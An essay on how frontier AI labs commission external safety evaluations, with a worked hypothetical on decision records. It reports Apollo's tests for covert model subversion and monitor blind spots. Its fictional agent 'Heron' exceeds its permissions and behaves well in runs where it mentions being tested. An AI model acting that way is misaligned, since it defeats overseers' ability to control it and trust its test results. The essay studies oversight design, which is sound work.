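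Financial auditors have faced the same conflict. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It let companies keep paying for their own audits, which suggests lawmakers saw the consulting work as the more urgent problem.

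Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. METR fits that standard better than Accenture does. But Accenture has staff and experience with business customers that a small nonprofit lacks, and Anthropic says it will also use other evaluators. If METR and Accenture examined the same questions separately, outsiders could see whether the paid evaluator consistently reached more favorable conclusions.

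### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. The company had already tried a smaller version in a summer 2026 pilot, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents.

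Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will get relevant code and training data, training-run records, and intermediate model versions, but only for the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI.

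OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion. For example, Apollo might find that training rewarded subversion, based on logs that OpenAI wants to keep secret. Readers would learn the conclusion and that the evidence was missing, but they would have to trust Apollo that the logs supported it.

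The rules are stricter for what employees say in conversation, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that might exist only in people's memories, such as why a worried team dropped its objection to a launch.

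METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the company's monitors, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

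Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It also plans to publish, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is mostly meant to help OpenAI, so it shouldn't count as an independent check.

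Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right problems. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then get information on "how evaluation results inform model release decisions".

Of the four, this comes closest to examining decisions. Its value will depend on what "information" includes. A description of the normal process would add little to the frameworks OpenAI has already published. Transluce could learn much more from the dated results, advice and final decision for a few specific launches, especially one that OpenAI delayed and one that it approved despite objections. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a good pair because outsiders can't tell whether both models faced the same standard.

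The table compares the four arrangements for which the companies or evaluators have described the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Agreed models, periods and questions | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests and safety documents |
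| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned |
| Funding | METR's own money | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear |
| Interviews | Employees generally | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Unclear | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
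| Publication | No veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Unclear | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence | Unclear | Unclear |
| Decisions | Included in principle | Not included | Not included | Planned for 2027 |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the agreements fall well short of this. She said only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before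 any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on OpenAI's list. Apollo can also suggest people for OpenAI to add, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. The complaint about control is stronger than the one about different terms, because a group studying one training run needs different records from a group studying test quality.

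Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see, because their code and training methods are valuable and every additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft helps to justify restricting files, but it is a weaker reason for choosing which employees evaluators can meet. Anthropic, which has similar secrets, protects them by excluding particular kinds of information instead.

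OpenAI hasn't yet given anyone employee-like access in the ordinary sense, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company's approval. OpenAI presents the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, and they may do that. thezvi, who considers the collaborations valuable, worries that the accord has replaced Altman's stronger promise. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the promise in a later one.

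The limits also affect which questions the evaluators ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. A company is unlikely to propose a claim about a problem it hasn't noticed. The claims about subversion are important, but none of the four initial assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

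### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood when their researchers spent six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After the three published a letter to its safety bodies, the company wrote on October 9 that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to its statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of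 trust’*.

Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI tied their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

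Both sides connect the dismissals with outside contact, since The Standard reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. Balesni seems to have shared some materials, because the letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, says he took care to remove sensitive details first. The two sides disagree about whether the men broke a rule and, if so, whether that was the real reason for dismissing them.

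The public evidence can't settle either point. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* says the reports don't identify the information or the group that received it. Korbak says he got nothing in writing. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private and that a back and forth wouldn't resolve anything. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissals that it can't publish, but outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it did.

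Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make it harder for evaluators to learn about problems. Suppose eight people at a company know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the evaluators. The evaluators then have an 83% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8^8). If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluators' chance falls to 34%.

Interviews don't fully replace people who volunteer information. If the company has 400 employees and the evaluators interview 20 at random, they again have about a 34% chance of interviewing at least one of the eight. If the company picks the 20, the chance depends on how it picks them. Evaluators can therefore miss the problem even when everyone they interview is honest.

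Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups now have reason to fear for their jobs. OpenAI answered that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. Outsiders could more easily judge who is right if the company published exactly what staff may tell an embedded evaluator. The agreement with Apollo does part of this by naming approved staff, but it offers little to an employee who isn't on the list and wants to talk to an evaluator without OpenAI knowing.

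### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's role with that of resident examiners, the government supervisors who work inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't refuse to admit examiners, choose them or end their inspection, and examiners can order the bank to fix the problems they find. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. However, METR can publish its findings, while examiners must normally keep theirs confidential.

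Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people with full access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

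Even with those powers and numbers, examiners have had trouble staying independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors hadn't acted sooner. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, partly because they thought they needed the banks' goodwill to get information. One person told him the deference had set in within their first three weeks on the job. Beim also found staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and he recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive.

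The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she wouldn't. The New York Fed said it dismissed her because of her performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the supervisory guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring wasn't a law or regulation, so the court never decided whether her finding was correct.

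Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on that September. In the recordings, officials have doubts about a Goldman deal but question the bank gently when they meet it. This is good evidence that the deference Beim described continued after his report. The recordings don't prove why she lost her job, and her case resembles the one at OpenAI in that respect.

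Her conflict was with her own employer, not with Goldman. Legal power over a bank doesn't help an examiner whose superiors want to avoid a confrontation. An evaluation organisation that wants a developer to invite it back could treat its staff the same way, so how METR handles internal dissent matters as much as its contract with Anthropic.

Bank supervisors rotate examiners, typically after no more than about five years at one bank, to limit their deference to the bank. An examiner who stays too long gets used to the bank's way of thinking, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings, and may find it awkward to criticise something they accepted last year. American law also makes many senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised.

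Rotation is difficult because each new examiner takes months to understand the bank, and AI evaluators have far fewer staff to rotate. Apollo's four months at OpenAI leave less time for loyalty to develop, but also less time to learn where the problems are. If the company decides whether to renew a short contract, the evaluator might lose the next assignment by writing a critical report. A fixed term that the company can't shorten, followed by a different team, would reduce both problems somewhat.

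### What would a full audit involve?

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's teams for policy research and readiness for human-level AI, set out a more ambitious arrangement in January 2026. His new institute, AVERI, launched that month with *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 47 co-authors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough by itself, because some details are legitimately secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Auditors would see the secret material and give everyone else a conclusion they could rely on.

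The framework has four levels of assurance. An audit at the first level examines particular systems for a limited time. The fourth requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The levels help readers judge how much a favourable report is worth, since a finding of no problems means little if the auditors saw only what the company chose to show them.

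OpenAI's agreements are closer to the first level, because they cover selected models or runs for a limited period. METR's role at Anthropic is broader and has no announced end, but METR still works largely with the company's own tools and records. If a monitor failed to log an incident, METR might never learn of it. Auditors who wanted to rule out deception would need to check independently that the records were complete, for example by comparing the computing power a company used with the training runs it reported.

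Secrecy can also help evaluators. A developer that sees a test's questions can train its models on them, and evaluators who work inside the company find it harder to hide the questions. Google DeepMind researchers William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum have described an arrangement in which Google can't see an evaluator's prompts. They expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

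Brundage's plan also needs standards for auditors to apply. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but AI developers write their own safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had both approved a launch, or that OpenAI's leadership had received the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. To decide whether the launch was acceptable, the auditor would need an agreed limit on risk. If the developer sets that limit, even a fully independent auditor can only report whether the company kept to it.

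## How can an evaluation team make its results count?

An evaluation team can make its results harder to ignore by recording the rule, the advice and the decision for every important test. An auditor needs those records to check whether a developer kept to its own rules. The British government has published guidance on this kind of work since 2015. It began developing it after errors forced it to cancel a competition to run one of the country's main railway lines.

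### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 the Department for Transport invited companies to bid for a contract of more than 13 years to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. If the winner ran out of money, the government could have to take over, so the department could require the winner's parent company to commit a loan. In August the department announced that First had beaten Virgin. In October it cancelled the competition because of flaws in how it had set the two companies' loans.

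The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) reconstructs what happened. Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry, sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, but his findings were severe. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), which used the same evidence, also found unclear responsibilities and inadequate checking.

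The department had a decision rule. In February it told bidders that it would run each bid through a model with 500 economic scenarios and increase the loan until the company went bust in few enough of them. Internally, it used a limit of 4.4%, or 22 of the 500.

The model was unsuited to this job because staff had built it to work out how the government and the operator would share the risk of a recession. It gave the loan amounts in 2010 prices, but officials read them as the cash sums the companies would need, so the loans were set nearly 50% too low. The model also assumed that a 1% fall in national income would reduce revenue by 1.4%, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8%. Accountants working for the inquiry estimated that at 1.8%, the risk of default could have been about 30%. The staff who developed the model seem to have thought that someone else was responsible for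 checking whether its output made sense.

A better model might not have been enough, because the committee that set the loans didn't follow the rule. None of the 14 officials who met on June 27 mentioned the February guidance. They chose figures that seemed appropriate, setting First's loan below the calculated amount and Virgin's above it. The draft minutes were short and the final version was even shorter, and Laidlaw's team couldn't establish exactly how the officials had arrived at the figures, even after interviewing all 14.

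Papers for senior officials and the minister then claimed that the loans were based on the 500 scenarios and kept the risk of default at 4.4%. The minister approved the award without an accurate account of how the committee had set the loans.

### What the government changed

In HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top civil servant, recommended that each important model have one senior owner, who confirms that its users understand its limitations. Many of the people his team consulted said lack of time was the biggest obstacle to good checking. Several also wanted analysts to be able to say "no" when a decision relied more heavily on a result than its quality justified.

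The first edition of HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015) turned this into guidance for analysts. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, agrees to the plan and accepts the result as fit for its purpose. The analyst designs and does the work. The assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checks were adequate. In a small project one person can have several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

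At an AI developer, the commissioner would be the decision owner and the analysts would be the evaluation team. The assurer could be an embedded evaluator or a colleague who had no part in the test. The approver could be the head of evaluations, who would vouch for the quality of the work but not decide on the launch.

The book claims to have improved the culture of checking in government, but it gives no measurements of whether decisions improved. Its advice rests mainly on practitioners' experience and on failures such as the West Coast competition. It also covers how to make analysis reliable more fully than how to get anyone to act on it. An evaluation team would have to add a decision rule, a way to record dissent, a written reply from the decision owner and a later check on its forecasts.

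### Before the test

Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent called Heron, and its chief technology officer must decide by April 30 whether to let all 900 of its engineers use it. The evaluation team plans to measure how often Heron exceeds its permissions in simulated tasks designed to elicit this behavior.

The team starts by writing down the decision, its owner and the deadline. The Government Analysis Function recommends that the commissioner sign a specification like this and, if possible, say how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. A decision rule also specifies the action for each possible result. Heron's team and the technology officer compare the losses from each possible mistake and set the threshold at a breach rate of 3%. If the whole 95% confidence interval is below 3%, every engineer gets access. If it is all above 3%, nobody does until the company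 has retrained Heron. If it includes 3%, a small group gets limited access while the team collects more data.

The danger is that someone will rewrite the rule after seeing the result. If a change is justified, the team should keep the old rule on record and report the decision under each version. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should approve the change, as the Columbia board recommended for NASA's waivers.

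Medicine provides some quantitative evidence for committing in advance. Of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome beforehand, only 8% did. Other things also changed over that period, and the trials tested treatments, not company decisions. But we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing the outcome that looked best.

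The team then schedules backwards from the decision. The technology officer needs three working days to read the advice and reply, the assurer needs four, the tests take ten, and three spare days allow for reruns. The team must therefore have the model 20 working days before April 30. If Heron arrives late, the team should cut some tests and say which ones, rather than reduce the assurer's time. The HM Treasury review similarly recommended that departments openly report when they didn't have time for proper checks.

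A schedule is useless if the launch date can't move. The existing West Coast contract ended in December 2012, and the department made no contingency plan for missing that date. At the end of July, a senior committee asked for more information about the winning bid, and officials had two days to provide it. The evidence for scheduling backwards consists of histories like this one, since nobody has compared teams that do it with teams that don't.

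### During the test

Plans change once testing starts. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to document changes to the plan and raise changes of method with the commissioner. An evaluation team should also record whether it had seen any results before each change. Replacing a broken task is routine before the team has scored anything, but needs a better explanation after Heron has failed it.

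The team should also keep the logs of runs that went wrong. It started 312 runs of Heron, and 12 crashed. Heron exceeded its permissions in six of the 300 that finished, or 2%. But an agent could crash a run by deleting something it had no permission to touch. If that happened in all 12 crashed runs, the rate would be 18 in 312, or 5.8%. The assurer can rule this out only by checking the logs of those runs.

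These logs can become so long that nobody reads them. The assurer should have access to the full log, while the decision owner should see only the changes that could affect the advice. The argument for keeping logs is mostly common sense, supported by cases such as the London Whale.

### The record on one page

Heron's team puts its advice on one page, which the technology officer completes with a reply:

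| | Heron: access for engineers |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether all 900 engineers may use Heron from April 30. The chief technology officer decides. |
| Rule, signed April 1 | Interval below 3%: access for everyone. Above 3%: retrain first. Includes 3%: limited access and more tests. |
| Result | Heron exceeded its permissions in 6 of 300 tasks (2.0%). |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval is 0.7% to 4.3%. Another 12 runs crashed, and the assurer found no breaches in their logs. |
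| Changes of method | The team replaced 20 tasks with a faulty tool on April 5, before scoring any runs. |
| Not tested | Tasks longer than eight hours, several copies of Heron working together, and any version trained after April 2. |
| Options | A: access for everyone. B: access for 50 engineers, who must approve any action outside the assigned project. C: no access until retraining. |
| Recommendation | B for 30 days, while the team runs 900 more tasks. |
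| Dissent | One analyst prefers C. Heron mentioned being tested in 40 runs and behaved well in all of them. Without those runs, the rate is 2.3% and the interval extends to 5.0%. |
| Forecast | Chance that a breach gets past the approval step within 30 days under B: lead analyst 20%, dissenter 60%. |
| Reopen the decision if | A breach gets past approval, Heron gets new training or permissions, or May 30 arrives. |
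| Owner's reply, April 29 | B, but with 100 engineers, because 50 won't use Heron enough to reveal problems. Not C, because the approval step should stop breaches. |

The team asks for 900 more tasks because the interval for all 1,200 tasks would end just below 3% if the breach rate stayed at 2%. Heron would then meet the rule for wider access. The May 30 deadline resembles the "sunset date" in the Government Analysis Function's guidance, after which nobody should use an analysis without reviewing it.

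Two studies, neither involving AI developers, give some support for the page's design. The page states the number of tasks as well as the interval because the officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment responded better to sample sizes. The study of American cities suggests that Option B would be easier to adopt if engineers already had to approve some agents' actions.

A one-page summary can still mislead if someone summarises it again. One West Coast paper said the loan reflected "the view taken by the Department" after it had adjusted the bid for risk. The version for a more senior committee left out those words, which were the only sign that officials had used their own judgement. The technology officer should therefore get the original page, including the row on what the team didn't test.

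### Dissent and the reply

Recording a dissent doesn't mean anyone will consider it, as the State Department found with its dissent on Iraqi weapons. A dissenter has a better chance of affecting the decision if she proposes a different action and makes a forecast that could prove her wrong. A decision owner who rejects the proposal should have to explain why in writing.

It matters who replies when someone raises a concern. Two days after the West Coast committee set the loans, a lawyer from an outside firm questioned whether it had followed the February guidance. She emailed the guidance to the project leader on July 2. He replied the same day that one paragraph supported the committee's approach. Within minutes she pointed out that the paragraph had to be read with the detailed method that followed it. Nobody formally escalated the matter. The Department for Transport inquiry also heard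 that officials felt inhibited about raising risks, partly because some senior colleagues seemed unreceptive.

The lawyer got a prompt written reply, but it came from the person running the project. For Heron, a reply from the product manager wouldn't count. Even the right person can just write "noted", and people may write less frankly if they expect a court or a newspaper to see the record. The assurer can send back an empty reply but can't make the owner think about the dissent. The support for written dissent and replies comes from case histories, which can't show how often these practices would change a decision.

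### Scoring the forecasts

After a decision, people tend to remember having been more right than they were. Written probabilities allow a team to check. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Heron's two analysts made four forecasts about the first 30 days:

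| Event | Lead analyst | Dissenter | Happened? | Lead's score | Dissenter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breach gets past the approval step | 20% | 60% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The larger test clears Heron | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Monitors catch at least 9 of 10 planted breaches | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| An engineer finds a way to switch off the approval step | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
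| Average | | | | 0.175 | 0.125 |

The dissenter did better only because of the first event. If no breach had got past the approval step, the lead analyst would have averaged 0.025 and the dissenter 0.175. A team needs dozens of forecasts before it can learn much about anyone's skill from the scores. With enough forecasts, it can also check calibration, meaning whether events an analyst gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

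An analyst gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is p but reports q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. If she changes a forecast to please the decision owner, she should expect a worse score.

Scoring doesn't work for the harms that matter most, because they are too rare. Suppose one analyst gives each release a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 0.1%. After 50 releases without one, their average scores differ by only about 0.0001. The chance of such a record was 61% if the first analyst is right and 95% if the second is, so it barely favours the second.

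Teams should score forecasts of steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as breaches, jailbreaks and missed alarms, because these happen often enough to count. If an analyst forecasts these steps badly, teams have reason to distrust the analyst's estimates of anything rarer, though forecasting them well doesn't guarantee good estimates of catastrophes.

Analysts can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so the assurer should help choose them. The decision can also prevent what an analyst predicted. If the company had retrained Heron and no breach had followed, that wouldn't have proved the dissenter wrong about option B. The team should make a forecast for each option and score only the forecasts for the option the owner chose.

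Some experimental evidence supports this practice. In forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability, and those volunteers got better Brier scores. This shows that people can learn to forecast better, but not that decision owners will listen to the best forecasters.

### Checklists completed for show

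Teams often turn a procedure like this into a checklist, as analysts at Britain's tax authority have done for their most important models. Evidence from surgery suggests that a checklist's effect depends heavily on how people use it. In eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff started using a World Health Organization checklist. Hospitals in Ontario later reported using it almost every time, yet their death rate barely changed, from 0.71% to 0.65%. Some staff there may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, although Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent, and neither comparison was randomised.

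A team that fills in Heron's full record for every minor update will soon start copying the previous record. The Government Analysis Function wants the amount of checking to depend on how much harm an error could do and how complicated the analysis is.

When Britain's energy department teaches staff to use its checking logbook, it gives them a model with errors planted in it. An evaluation team could test whether its own checks are really being done by occasionally planting an error in a draft record, such as a wrong interval or a missing crash log, and telling only the approver. If the assurer signs the draft without finding the error, the approver corrects it before the draft reaches the decision owner and knows to trust that assurer's signature less.
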